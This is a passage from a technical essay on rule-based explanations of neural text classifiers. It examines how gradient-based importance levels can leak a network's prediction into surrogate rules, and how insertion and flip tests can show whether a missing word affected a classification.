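The levels raise fidelity by 13 to 23 percentage points. For the third network, the rules differ from its output on only 3 notes in 10,000. The 2021 version also applies the method to other clinical data and to sentiment analysis, and reports high fidelity throughout. One of the sentiment datasets is SST2, a public collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

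The rules themselves look good too. One septic rule has eleven conditions and covers 17,466 notes without an error. Three conditions require a word to have the level ++: "infection", "hyperglycemia" and "altered". The other eight require these skipgrams to be absent:

- "to exclude"
- "evidence infection ."
- "no infection ."
- "no infection"
- "negative infection"
- "or of infection"
- "fungal infection other"
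- "of infection in the"

This is close to the labelling rule. "Hyperglycemia" and "altered" (from "altered mental status") supply the two clinical signs, and "infection" supplies the infection term. Most of the absent skipgrams negate an infection, so their absence corresponds to the requirement that the infection term is not negated. These absence conditions make much more sense than "did = 0" or "moon = 0".

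A non-septic rule requires only that the terms "tachypnea", "meningitis", "urinary tract", "endocarditis" and "hyperglycemia" be absent (value 0). It covers 16,015 notes, again without an error, but it misstates the labelling rule. A note could lack all five terms and still be septic because it mentions pneumonia, a fast heartbeat and an abnormal white-cell count.

The rule works because of how Sushil and colleagues built the notes. A note with an infection sentence also has a sentence about each of the six signs, so a note without "tachypnea" and "hyperglycemia" is almost certainly one of the filler notes. The rule covers 16,015 notes, almost exactly 80% of the 20,000 filler notes, which fits this explanation because 80% is a common share to use for training. The absence conditions reflect a real pattern in the data, but that pattern would not carry over to real hospital notes.

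The importance scores did less well than the rules when checked against the words known to determine each label, including words of negation. Sushil and colleagues counted how many of these words were among those the network's gradients ranked highest. With the dot product, the average share was between 26.0% and 50.2%, depending on the network, and the most accurate network had the lowest average. They point out that this network may have found another way to solve the task, but a high importance level is not a reliable sign that a word belongs to the labelling rule.

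### What 0 can mean

In the 2018 newsgroup rules, 0 always meant that a word was missing. In UNRAVEL, which keeps only the top skipgrams in each text, 0 could also mean that the word was present but 50 other skipgrams ranked higher. Such a word gets no level even if its gradient is not zero.

One of the rules from 2019 suggests that this happens. The levels then were positive, negative and absent. The rule assigns a note to the septic category if "meningitis" is positive and "tachypnea", "urinary tract" and "source infection" are absent, and it is right for 1,474 of 1,556 notes. But "meningitis" is an infection term, so every note that contains it should also have a sentence about tachypnea. If Sushil and colleagues built the notes as they describe, "tachypnea = absent" probably means that the word ranked too low to be kept, since it can hardly be missing from these 1,556 notes.

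That would also explain why the rule seems medically backwards. Fast breathing is a sign of sepsis, so its absence should make sepsis less likely. The condition is no longer strange if it means that the word is present but has little influence, perhaps because other signs already determine the prediction, even though it looks like a condition that the word is absent.

A 0 of this kind can also carry information about other parts of the text. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, study a related problem in systems where one network selects the important inputs and replaces the rest with 0, and a second network makes a prediction from the result. In their example, temperature determines which drinks affect a café's profit. The first network can set the temperature to 0 on every warm day, and the second can learn that 0 means warm. Temperature then looks unimportant on those days,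 although the system still depends on it.

Ellinson and colleagues prevent this by replacing the inputs with random values from the data, so that no fixed value can serve as a signal. UNRAVEL does not train its ranking to send signals, so the danger is smaller. But PART will use any pattern in the zeros that helps it match the network, including patterns in the set of words crowded out of the top 50.

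### Words that count against the conclusion

The last rule in the 2018 electronics list has a single condition, "program = -1". It covers 15 posts, and the network assigned 10 of them to electronics. The value -1 means that the word "program" made electronics less likely for those 10 posts, so it cannot be the reason for the prediction. At best it is a despite-term, a true condition that counted against the prediction.

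Other rules combine such words with words that helped. The first electronics rule requires "just = -1" and "use = 1", and another requires "just = -1" and "don = 1". A rule for space requires "idea = 1" and "probably = -1", and is right for 3 out of 3 posts. Sushil and colleagues conclude that function words, perhaps those related to modality (how certain or necessary something is), are often important to the network.

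That may be true, but it doesn't explain how such ordinary words can identify a topic. The rule with "just" and "use" makes no mistakes, yet two words found in all kinds of writing are very unlikely to pick out electronics posts so well by their presence alone. Much of the rule's accuracy must come from the signs, which depend on which category the network has predicted.

This dependence also means that anyone applying a rule to a new post must first get the network's prediction, which is what the rule is supposed to give. Checking whether "just = -1" holds requires running the network, seeing which category it predicts, and computing the gradient for that category. For UNRAVEL, it also requires ranking the skipgrams and applying the cut-offs between levels.

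### How a level reveals the prediction

The problem is easiest to see with two categories. If the outputs are probabilities, they add up to 1, so anything that raises one must lower the other by the same amount:

∂p(non-septic) / ∂x = -∂p(septic) / ∂x

Suppose a word always pushes a network towards septic. Its importance level is positive when the network predicts septic, because the word supports that prediction, and negative when the network predicts non-septic, because the word counts against it. The sign of the level therefore always shows which class the network predicted.

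The word doesn't even have to matter. Take a network that predicts septic when the following score is above 0, and converts the score into a probability with the usual logistic function:

score = 3 × tachypnea + 0.1 × patient - 1

Here are two notes that both contain "patient":

| | Note with "tachypnea" | Note without "tachypnea" |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.1 | -0.9 |
| Probability of septic | 0.89 | 0.29 |
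| Prediction | septic | non-septic |
| Gradient of p(septic) for "patient" | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| Gradient of the predicted category for "patient" | 0.010 | -0.021 |
| Sign of the level | + | - |

A rule learner can produce "IF patient = + THEN septic, ELSE non-septic". If every note contains "patient", this rule has perfect fidelity, even though the prediction comes from "tachypnea". Deleting "patient" would change the scores to 2.0 and -1.0 but would not change either prediction.

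UNRAVEL's ranking would probably remove a word this weak from a long note, but it would keep one with a strong and consistent effect. That word's sign would reveal the prediction in the same way.

With more than two categories, the sign gives away less. For a softmax output, the gradient for category m is:

∂p(m) / ∂x = p(m) × (w(m) - w̄)

In this formula, w(m) is how fast the score for category m rises with the word, and w̄ is the average of these rates over all categories, weighted by their probabilities. If "circuit" raises the electronics score more than any other score, its level is 1 whenever the network predicts electronics. When the network predicts the category whose score rises least with the word, the level is -1. For the categories in between, the level could be 1 or -1.

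The rule "circuit = 1" made no mistakes in the 2018 list, partly because of how the study defined the value 1. If the network had assigned a post containing "circuit" to medicine, the word would probably have had the value -1 in that post, and the rule would not have covered it. The perfect record therefore doesn't show that the network assigns every post containing "circuit" to electronics.

A rule from the 2019 study is even easier to misread. Its condition is "infection = neg", its conclusion is non-septic, and it is right for 2,899 of 2,985 notes (97%). By the published definition, "neg" means that the word counted against the network's prediction. Where the network predicted non-septic, "infection" therefore pushed towards septic. The rule is right so often because "infection" nearly always pushes towards septic when it opposes the network's prediction. But a reader could easily think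 the rule means that "infection" made sepsis less likely, perhaps because the notes denied that there was an infection.

Absence conditions don't have this problem, at least in the 2018 study, because a missing word has the value 0 whichever category the network predicts. They are the only conditions whose values can't reveal the network's prediction, but they also depend least on the network.

### Research on leaking explanations

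Researchers call this kind of problem leakage or encoding. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained a method called L2X to select one important pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and a second network to name the digit from that selection. The second network was right 96% of the time. One pixel cannot contain that much information about a digit, so the selecting network must have recognized the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position.

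They also warn that retraining a model on the selected inputs does not solve the problem, because the new model can learn the code. Similarly, PART is a new model trained on levels, and if the levels encode the predictions, it can learn to decode them.

*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) comes closest to the case of importance levels. Most popular methods produce explanations that depend on a chosen category. The paper proves that such an explanation, when computed for the true category, can predict that category better than the complete input can. In one example, a discharge note contains "denies chest pain", and leaving out "denies" could make the patient's chance of returning to hospital appear to be 80% when it is really 55%.

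They also prove that explanations computed for the predicted category do not leak the true category on average. The network computes its prediction from the input, so such an explanation adds no information about the true category beyond what the input contains. But the result does not protect fidelity scores from leakage, because fidelity compares the rules with the prediction itself, and an importance level computed from the prediction can reveal that prediction completely.

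*Don't be fooled* is about which inputs an explanation selects, while the leak in importance levels comes mainly from their signs. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a more general definition that helps connect the two. An explanation encodes the label if the choice of inputs gives information about the label beyond what the values of those inputs give. For instance, an explanation could show a patient's height whenever pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour whenever it is not. Neither fact is related to pneumonia, but which one appears reveals whether pneumonia is likely.

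We can apply the same idea to levels by asking whether they reveal more than the word's presence does. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses a measure of this kind for image classifiers that first identify concepts, such as "has wings", and then choose a category. Task leakage occurs when the classifier's representation of a concept contains more information about the category than the concept itself does. In the sepsis example, "patient" occurs in both notes, so its presence contains no information about the prediction. If both predictions are equally common, the word's level contains one bit of information, which is enough to determine the prediction.

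That paper also points out that closing off extra channels can make such a classifier much worse at its task. This is a good reason to tolerate some leakage in a system built to classify, but a much weaker one in a surrogate, because the network can already classify the texts and the rules are meant to explain how.

High scores on standard tests do not rule out leakage either. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) studied comprehensiveness, a score for how much a model's confidence falls when someone deletes the words in an explanation. They added a program that recognized such altered texts and changed the model's confidence on them. This raised the score for randomly chosen words in film reviews from 0.01 to 0.65 without changing the predictions on normal reviews. They also showed that simple codes for the label could get the best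 possible score on EVAL-X, a test that Jethani and colleagues designed in 2021 to detect such codes.

Puli and colleagues later proved that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score cannot be encoding if it may select any number of inputs. But if explanations may select only one input, an encoding explanation can score higher than a non-encoding one. This exception is important because people usually want short explanations.

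### Evidence in the published rules

The two electronics lists that Sushil and colleagues fitted to the true categories amount to an accidental experiment on leakage. In one list, 1 means only that a word is present. In the other, the value comes from gradients computed for each post's true category. Three rules appear in both lists:

| Rule for electronics | Original words | Words recoded with gradients |
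|---|---|---|
| circuit = 1 | 53 of 55 right | 53 of 53 right |
| people = 0 AND electronics = 1 | 31 of 34 right | 27 of 28 right |
| people = 0 AND motorola = 1 | 16 of 19 right | 16 of 16 right |

The "circuit" rule gives the clearest comparison because it comes first in both lists, so no earlier rule could have removed any posts. The recoding kept all 53 electronics posts and dropped the two others, which still contain "circuit" but no longer have the value 1 for it. Most likely the value became -1, because "circuit" counts against whatever category those posts belong to. The rule's two mistakes disappeared because the recoding used each post's correct category.

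Sushil and colleagues suggested that the 2% gain in F-score from the recoding came from the network's ability to generalize. This is possible, but leakage would also raise the score, so the gain is much weaker evidence that the gradients are useful than it first seems.

Two rules about the network's predictions show the effect more clearly. In the electronics list, the rule "just = -1" and "don = 1" is right for 11 out of 11 posts. In the medicine list, the rule "just = -1" and "don = -1" is right for 4 out of 4. All 15 posts contain both words, so their presence cannot separate the two topics. The rules differ only in the sign of "don", which was computed after the network had chosen a topic.

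### What else the gradients may add

Leakage is unlikely to explain everything. Sushil and colleagues had good reason to use gradients, because rules fitted to the original input might capture "completely different patterns despite the same outputs". If two networks give the same output for every text but respond to different words, rules based only on the texts and outputs would be identical for both, while rules based on gradients could differ.

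Gradients can also contain information about context, because a word's effect in a recurrent network may depend on the words before it. For example, "infection" could push the prediction towards septic in "signs of infection" and towards non-septic in "no infection". A presence condition treats these cases alike, but an importance level can distinguish them. That would improve the rules and could explain part of the gain of 13 to 23 points.

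The long septic rule offers some support for this. It requires "infection = ++" but also excludes "no infection" and "negative infection", which would be unnecessary if the sign of "infection" always revealed the prediction. The extra conditions suggest that "infection" is sometimes ++ in notes that the network classifies as non-septic, as one would expect if the network takes negation into account. They do not prove this, since a tree-based learner can include unnecessary conditions.

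The fidelity figures cannot show how much of the gain comes from leakage, because they compare rules without gradients to rules that have both the useful information and the leak. Arithmetically, leakage could account for the whole gain, since a single strong word with a consistent effect can reveal the prediction for any note in which it has an importance level.

### A test with one fixed category

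Computing every level for the same category, whatever the network predicts, would separate the two effects. For the sepsis notes, a positive level would then always mean that a skipgram pushed the network towards septic. In the example with "patient", the level would be positive in both notes, so readers could not infer the prediction from it. But if negation reverses the effect of "infection", the level would still change sign between "signs of infection" and "no infection".

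For a two-category network, this requires almost no new computation. In every note that the network classifies as non-septic, one would swap ++ with -- and + with -, and leave the zeros unchanged. This works if the outputs add up to 1, the ranking doesn't depend on sign and the cut-offs are symmetrical. In the newsgroup study, one would fit the electronics list using the gradient of the electronics output for every post, and fit each of the other lists using the gradient of its own category's output.

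Then one would fit the rules again and compare three versions, all with the same skipgrams and the same rule learner:

- **Presence only:** each skipgram is either present or absent.
- **Fixed category:** each skipgram has a level for septic.
- **Predicted category:** each skipgram has a level for the network's prediction, as in UNRAVEL.

The gain from the first version to the second would show what the gradients add about the network's response to words in context. Any further gain in the third version would be largely due to leakage, because PART's input would reveal the answer it is supposed to predict. If the fixed-category rules also reached about 99%, leakage would explain little of the published fidelity. If they reached only around 80%, leakage would explain most of the improvement.

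Small leaks could remain in the fixed version. For example, gradients shrink when a network is very confident, so the difference between + and ++ might leak information if the network is usually more confident about one category. The test also assumes that the original program followed the published definition. If the program always took the gradient of a single septic output, the levels were fixed from the start and there was no leak through their signs.

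Fixed levels would also be easier to read. "Infection = -" would mean in every note that the word made sepsis less likely, which is how most people would read it anyway. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues recommend using category-based explanations with one fixed category for all cases to find out what raises or lowers its probability.

Another way to avoid the leak is to drop the gradients' signs. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), which introduced the saliency maps that the 2018 study adapted, used only the size of each gradient. With two categories whose probabilities add up to 1, the size is the same for both, so it doesn't depend on which one the network chose. But the rules would no longer show whether a word counted for or against a category.

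Refitting the rules is an essential part of the test, as similar work on images shows. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) studies classifiers that explain their output by pointing to parts of a picture, although information from the rest of the picture can leak into those parts. The study blocked this leakage and measured accuracy both before and after retraining:

| Classifier and pictures | With leakage | Leakage blocked | Blocked and retrained |
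|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoViT, flowers | 96.3% | 0.7% | 17.5% |
| PDiscoFormer, flowers | 99.6% | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| PDiscoFormer, dogs | 85.7% | 28.6% | 75.3% |

ProtoViT depended almost entirely on the leak, while PDiscoFormer barely needed it for flowers. For dogs, PDiscoFormer seemed to depend heavily on the leak, but retraining restored most of the lost accuracy. Testing UNRAVEL's existing rules on fixed levels could be just as misleading, because PART chose those rules for levels that had a different meaning.

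Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans provide materials for the test in *rnn_expl_rules*, which contains the program behind UNRAVEL and supports SST2, a dataset with two categories that needs no special permission. The sepsis notes would make the better test because their labelling rule is known and includes negation, but they require access to MIMIC-III.

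## Testing whether a missing word made a difference

Anyone who has the network can test an absence condition directly with an insertion test, which means adding the missing word and running the network again. If a rule gives the absence of "medication" as a condition for electronics, the test shows whether the network still chooses electronics when "medication" is added. Like a fidelity score, the test uses only the network's outputs, but it gets them for an altered text that probably isn't in the original collection.

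### What adding a word can reveal

Take an invented classifier that decides whether a programming question should get the tag "C#", the name of a programming language. It computes:

score = 3 × "C#" + 2 × ".NET" - 0.5 × "PHP" - 3 × "Java" - 1

Each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The classifier converts the score into a probability with the logistic function and assigns the tag if the probability is above 0.5. PHP and Java are other languages, and .NET is a software platform that C# programs commonly use.

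A question that contains ".NET" and none of the other three words scores 1 and gets the tag. Here is what happens if we add one word to it:

| Word added | Score | Probability of C# | Role of the word's absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 1 | 0.73 | |
| Java | -2 | 0.12 | needed for the tag |
| PHP | 0.5 | 0.62 | helped, but not needed |
| file | 1 | 0.73 | irrelevant |
| C# | 4 | 0.98 | counted against the tag |

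"NOT Java", "NOT PHP", "NOT file" and "NOT C#" are all true of the original question and would look equally valid in a rule. But only "NOT Java" describes an absence that the tag depended on. "NOT C#" is a despite-term, because the classifier assigned the tag even though that word was missing.

Each answer applies to only one text. If the question had contained "C#" as well as ".NET", adding "Java" would have lowered the score from 4 to 1, and the tag would have stayed. The absence of "Java" would then have helped the score without being needed for the tag.

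### The flip test in LENp

*Extending Logic Explained Networks to Text Classification* (Jain, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a rule with this kind of despite-term. The paper uses a Logic Explained Network (LEN), a neural network designed to produce a logical rule for each prediction. A LEN can classify texts itself or act as a surrogate for another model. In the example, someone asks which .NET collection to use for a programming task, the predicted tag is C#, and the rule is "NOT C# AND .NET".

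This explanation is absurd, since nobody would think that a question is about C# because it doesn't mention C#. The mistake comes from how LEN builds its rules. It calculates an importance score for each word and tag from the weights that connect the word to the network's first layer, and it keeps the words that score at least 0.5. It then writes each one as a presence condition if the text contains it and as an absence condition if not.

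The importance score doesn't show whether a word counts for or against the tag. "C#" has a high score because its presence is strong evidence for the tag. When the word is missing, LEN still includes it in the rule as "NOT C#", because that is the only condition on the word that is true of the text.

Jain and colleagues' improved version, LENp, checks each condition with a flip test:

1. Record the model's probability for the predicted tag.
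2. Flip one condition in the rule, by adding the word if it is absent or removing it if it is present.
3. Run the model again.
4. Keep the condition as a "good term" if the probability fell, and discard it as a "bad term" if the probability rose.

Adding "C#" to the question raises the probability of the C# tag, so LENp discards "NOT C#" and the rule becomes simply ".NET".

If the probability stays the same, the condition is good according to the paper's description but bad according to its pseudocode. Discarding it seems right, because an irrelevant absence is no reason for a prediction. But the bad conditions then include both irrelevant absences and absences that counted against the tag. The good conditions are mixed too, since in the invented classifier LENp would keep "NOT PHP" along with "NOT Java", although only the absence of "Java" was needed. It would be more informative to print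 the change in probability next to each condition and mark the ones that change the tag.

### How much the flip test improved the rules

Jain and colleagues measured faithfulness with AUC-MoRF (area under the most-relevant-first perturbation curve). They changed the input features one after another, starting with those the explanation ranked highest, and averaged the model's probability for its original prediction across these changes. A lower score suggests a more faithful explanation, because changing the features that matter to the model should quickly lower that probability.

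| Method | AUC-MoRF |
|---|---|
| LEN | 0.4985 |
| LENp | 0.0489 |
| LIME, inputs grouped into ranges | 0.4413 |
| LIME, original inputs | 0.3919 |

This is a large improvement, but the model explained was a random forest (many decision trees that vote), not a neural network. The test covered 100 samples and only three tags: C#, Java and Python.

Some of the improvement also follows from how LENp chooses conditions. It keeps those that lower the probability when flipped, and AUC-MoRF gives better scores to explanations whose features lower the probability when changed. A rule with "NOT C#" scores badly because adding "C#" raises the probability. The result is good evidence that LEN's rules contained many conditions that did not support the prediction, but weaker evidence that the shorter rules describe how the forest reached its decision.

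Jain and colleagues also tested whether the rules could expose a biased model. They planted two meaningless features in 30% of the C# training questions and 5% of the others, so that the model would learn to associate them with C#. Over 20 runs, the global rules from LENp revealed the bias 80% of the time, compared with 10% for LEN and at most 5% for LIME. When they planted the features in 35% of the C# questions instead, the figures were 95% for LENp, 55% for LEN and at most 25% for LIME.

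It isn't clear how much of this is due to the flip test, because LENp also differs from LEN in how it combines local rules into global ones. LEN adds common local rules one by one if they improve accuracy, while LENp tries every combination of a small number of them and keeps the best. The planted features were also added to the questions, so finding them did not require working out which missing words mattered.

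Finally, 26 people filled in a survey that compared LENp with LIME. Thirteen had experience in machine learning, ten in computer science and three in neither. They found the two kinds of explanation about equally easy to understand for a single prediction. LENp did better when they had to judge a whole classifier:

| Task | Correct with LIME | Correct with LENp |
|---|---|---|
| Find the word that a classifier should ignore | 16 of 26 (61.5%) | 22 of 26 (84.6%) |
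| Choose the classifier that generalizes better | 13 of 26 (50.0%) | 19 of 26 (73.1%) |

In the printed questionnaire, LIME comes first in every task, so practice may have helped people with LENp. The word to ignore was "add", which Jain and colleagues had inserted into half of the C# training questions, so this task was again about a word's presence. One sample rule explained a Python tag partly by the absence of "android", "c#" and "php", but people only rated how easy it was to understand. Nobody compared rules with and without despite-terms. The survey supports using rules instead of importance scores to inspect a classifier, but it does not show whether the flip test helped anyone.

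### Why removing words is not enough

Most tests of this kind only remove words. Anchors, for example, searches for a few words that are sufficient for the prediction. To evaluate a candidate set, it makes many copies of the text, in which each word outside the set has a 1/2 probability of being replaced by the placeholder "UNK". The set's precision is the share of copies that keep the original prediction. By default, Anchors looks for the shortest set with a precision of at least 0.95.

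Suppose a classifier labels a text as electronics whenever "battery" is present and "medication" is absent. For "The battery is flat", Anchors would return "battery" with a precision of 1, since none of the copies contains "medication". The reader would reasonably conclude that "battery" is enough, but adding "medication" would change the output. Anchors can't identify the absence of "medication" as necessary because it never tests a copy with that word added.

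Lopardo and colleagues found that a word in the text can also drop out of the explanation for a similar reason. Their toy classifier requires both "very" and "good". If a review contains "very" four times, Anchors includes it in the explanation, but if the review contains it five times, Anchors usually leaves it out. The chance that all five copies get replaced is 1/32, so "good" alone has a precision of 31/32, or about 0.97. With four copies the precision would be 15/16, or about 0.94, which is just below the required level. The classifier requires "very" equally in both cases, but Anchors underestimates its importance because the sampling rarely removes every copy. For a missing word, the sampling never adds it.

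Anchors can also use a language model to choose replacement words, which might occasionally add the missing word, but the final explanation still lists only words from the original text. According to Lopardo and colleagues, *Improving Anchor-based Explanations* (Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët, 2020) proposed an extension that also uses absent words.

Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, use removal in a stricter way. They define an explanation as a set of words that meets three requirements:

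- All the words are in the document.
- Removing all of them changes the predicted category.
- Removing only some of them does not.

A set of words supports a causal claim if the classifier would have given a different answer without them. Martens and Provost looked for such sets in a collection of 25,706 web pages labelled as adult or non-adult. With a limit of 30 words per explanation, they could explain 84% of the adult classifications they examined for a linear classifier. The smallest explanations averaged about 15 words.

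But they mostly set aside the opposite question, why a page was *not* classified as adult. Non-adult is the default category, which a page gets if there is no evidence that it is adult. They write that such a page often contains none of the many word combinations that could have changed the result. Removing words from an ordinary recipe page is unlikely to make a classifier label it as adult.

Removing words can explain a default classification if those words outweigh the evidence for the other category. For each of the 46 adult pages that the classifier had missed, Martens and Provost found words whose removal would have corrected the mistake. On one page these were "watch" and "bikini". Finding such words is useful for repairing a classifier, but it doesn't show which missing words, if added, would have produced the adult label.

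A decision tree's path to a default category can include tests for absent words, but Martens and Provost point out that the path doesn't show which of those absences were responsible for the classification. A rule list's ELSE line doesn't show this either.

In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) trained versions of RoBERTa, a language model, on ten-word sentences whose category depended only on whether the name "John" was present. They gave every word in a sentence a relevance score. In sentences with "John", the name's score stood out, and the scores were almost the same for every version of the model. Sentences in the other category had no equivalent word, and their scores agreed less between versions, with correlations of about 0.7. The highest scores in these sentences tended to be near the beginning and end and around the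 word that had replaced the name.

The correct explanation for that category is that "John" is missing, but scores for the words in the sentence cannot show this. *What is Missing?* (2026) identifies the same limitation in standard explanations of image classifiers. Inserting "John" and checking whether the prediction changes would be a much better test.

### Searching for the smallest addition

An insertion test checks a word chosen in advance, but one can also search for any addition that would change the category. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, call such an addition a pertinent negative, meaning something whose absence is necessary for the classification. They borrow the term from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of sputum and chills points to flu.

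For an input x, they look for the addition δ that minimizes:

c × loss(δ) + β × Σ|δᵢ| + Σδᵢ² + γ × ‖(x + δ) - AE(x + δ)‖²

The loss compares the scores that the network gives to the altered input x + δ:

loss(δ) = max(score of original category - highest score of any other category, -κ)

The loss falls as another category overtakes the original one, until the lead reaches κ. The next two terms keep the addition small, and the sum of absolute values also favours changing few inputs. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce realistic inputs. It reproduces unrealistic ones poorly, so the last term penalizes them. The constants c, β and γ set the weight of each part. The search may only add to the input.

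For one handwritten 3, the search found that adding a short horizontal line at the top would have turned it into a 5. The absence of that line is part of the reason the network classified the image as a 3. Dhurandhar and colleagues distinguish this kind of absence, a pertinent negative that supports the network's answer, from features that are present but count against that answer and support a different one.

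The method suits digit images because a pixel value of 0 has an obvious meaning. It is black and represents empty background. Raising the value turns the pixel grey and eventually white, the colour of the digit, so every step of the search is still an image.

In a bag of words, 0 also means that something is absent, but the values in between usually don't correspond to any text. The search might add 0.05 of "medication", 0.04 of "doctor" and tiny amounts of many other words, which nobody could write as a post. Token embeddings are even less suitable because a missing word has no embedding in the input for the search to increase, and a vector of zeros at some position in the text is an unfamiliar input rather than a missing word.

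Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, let the user choose another default value at which each feature counts as "turned off". This may help with measurements such as income, but it's hard to see what the default embedding for a missing word would be.

They also treat a pertinent negative as the smallest change of any kind that produces a different category. This makes it easier to compute for many common models, but the change may remove something from the input, so for absence conditions one would have to allow only additions again.

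Artelt and Hammer consider an input with every feature turned off. If the model gives it the same category as the original input, no feature needs to be present to get that category. They suggest reporting only the pertinent negative in such cases. The same applies to a default category for texts. For example, an empty page would presumably be classified as non-adult.

Yes-or-no features avoid the problem of in-between values if the search is limited to 0 and 1. Dhurandhar and colleagues' data on company invoices come fairly close to this, with features such as whether the vendor is on a list of forbidden parties. For one medium-risk invoice, the pertinent negative was that the vendor was not on the list, and an expert agreed that the invoice would otherwise "most definitely be blocked". Experts accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. Words would work similarly if the search tried adding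 whole words instead of fractions of words.

*Let the CAT out of the bag* (Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, 2021) adapted the approach to text. Its method looks for a few edits that change the category and uses a language model to keep the result fluent. If an edit replaces one word with another, though, we can't tell whether removing the old word or adding the new one changed the category.

### An insertion test for "medication = 0"

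The nine-condition rule from the 2018 newsgroup study would be a good place to try an insertion test. To find out whether the absence of "medication" mattered for the 36 posts that both the rule and the network assign to electronics, one could do the following:

1. Take the 36 posts and record the network's probability for electronics.
2. Add "medication" once to each post, recalculate the TF-IDF vector and run the network again.
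3. Do the same with 100 random control words that are missing from the post and about as common as "medication" in the collection.
4. Do the same with other medical words, such as "drug" and "patient".
5. Compare how often the category changes, and note the new category.

The random words are necessary because adding almost any word can have some effect. As Lopardo and colleagues note, scikit-learn by default rescales each TF-IDF vector to a length of 1. Suppose a very short post has four words with a value of 5 each. The vector's length is 10, so each value becomes 0.5. Adding a word with a value of 7 increases the length to about 12.2, and the original four values drop to 0.41. The evidence for electronics is now 18% weaker, whatever the new word means. A post that was only just classified as electronics might change category for this reason alone.

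Suppose the results were as follows (these numbers are invented):

| Word added | Posts that leave electronics | Posts that move to medicine |
|---|---|---|
| medication | 12 of 36 | 11 of 36 |
| other medical words, average | 11 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| random words, average | 2 of 36 | 0.5 of 36 |

The absence of "medication" would then have been needed for 12 of the posts. Judging by the results for random words, the word's meaning was responsible in about 10 of those. But other medical words would have almost the same effect, so the rule's condition would stand for the absence of medical vocabulary, which would support the modest version of the claim about elimination. In the other 24 posts, the network would still choose electronics with "medication" present, although the rule lists the word's absence as a condition for all 36.

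If adding "medication" changed the classification of only about two posts, the condition that it be absent would look like a by-product of RIPPER. If adding it moved posts to cryptography, its absence would matter, but the explanation that it rules out medicine would be wrong. A few control words, such as "orbit", can have large effects that the average doesn't show, so it also helps to count how many of the 100 control words have as large an effect as "medication".

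The rule list should also be run on the altered posts, since adding "medication" makes the nine-condition rule fail, but a later rule might still assign the post to electronics. Comparing the list's new outputs with the network's would show whether the list still imitates the network well when a word it tests for is changed.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, carry out a similar test in the opposite direction. They start with features that are associated with a label in the training data. For example, in a collection of sentence pairs called MNLI, "never" is associated with the label for pairs that contradict each other. To find out whether a network uses such a feature, one language model edits it out of the text. A program checks that the feature is gone, and another language model checks that the meaning relevant to the label has stayed the same. They then measure the change in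 probability:

Δp = p(label | edited text) - p(label | original text)

A feature passes if the average change is negative, large enough and statistically significant. Nine of ten features passed for the language model BERT but only six for RoBERTa, although both were trained on the same data. On sentiment data, none passed. A rule learner given only the data could not distinguish these cases.

The default procedure sometimes removes several features from a text at once, so an effect may come from the combination rather than from any one feature. A stricter version, used for one dataset, removes one feature and preserves the others. An insertion test should likewise add only the missing word.

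For a network that reads whole sentences, the control can be a sentence that differs from the test sentence in one word. One could add "The parcel contained medication" to one copy of the post and "The parcel contained stationery" to another. Both copies grow by the same amount, which matters because length can affect the prediction. Loncour and colleagues considered deleting the name from their second category instead of replacing it, but sentence length would then have revealed the category.

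*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) compares words by matching sentences in which different words appear in similar contexts. In one context, "refreshing" makes the sentence positive while "rare" makes it negative, so "refreshing" probably has a real effect on the label. If replacing "spielberg" with other words rarely changes the label, the name's association with good reviews is probably accidental.

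### Limits of insertion tests

The result can depend on where the word is inserted. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2018) examines networks with filters that respond to short sequences of words. In one filter, "not" in a particular slot lowers the score below the threshold, so the filter doesn't respond. The same word a little further along in the text might not have this effect. Trying several positions and reporting how much the result varies would be more sensible than choosing the position with the largest effect.

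A word can also have several senses. "Key" in "encryption key" suggests cryptography, but "key" in "press any key" could easily come from a post about electronics. A bag-of-words classifier treats them alike, so the test has the same result for both. For a network that uses context, the experimenter has to choose a sense, and the rule "key = 0" doesn't indicate which one.

Inserting a word into the middle of a sentence can make the text ungrammatical, and the network may respond to that instead of to the word. Lopardo and colleagues raise the same concern about the meaningless sentences that Anchors creates with its placeholder. Writing a fluent new sentence avoids this problem but adds other words, and even a good control sentence may not cancel their effects. For example, "parcel" and "medication" together might suggest a pharmacy, while "parcel" and "stationery" might suggest an office.

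Testing every missing word is computationally manageable for the newsgroup network, which is small. Its vocabulary had 30,346 words, so if each of the 36 posts contains about 100 of them, the test takes about 1.1 million runs.

Deciding what to do with the results is harder, because hundreds of absences could be needed. Any strong sign of medicine, cryptography or space might move a borderline post out of electronics. Dhurandhar and colleagues warn that pertinent negatives could overwhelm the reader when categories are very different, and they think such explanations are most useful for telling similar categories apart. A rule that lists "medication" and "key" but omits hundreds of equally important absences may be correct about those two and still give a misleading picture of the network.

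Testing words one at a time can also miss absences that matter only together. Suppose a post has an electronics score of 3 and its medicine score is:

medicine = 2 × doctor + 2 × medication

Adding either word alone gives medicine a score of 2, and the classifier still predicts electronics, but adding both gives medicine a score of 4 and changes the prediction. Single-word tests would therefore show that neither absence was needed, although the prediction depended on at least one of the words being missing. LENp's flip test also misses this kind of dependence because it changes one condition at a time.

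Testing all pairs from the newsgroup vocabulary would take about 460 million runs for each post, and testing larger groups would be impractical. Martens and Provost had a similar problem with the number of combinations when removing words, so at each step they expanded the set that had moved the score furthest towards another category. The same search could add words instead. It would find "doctor" and "medication", since each raises the medicine score on its own, but it could easily miss two words that have an effect only when they occur together.

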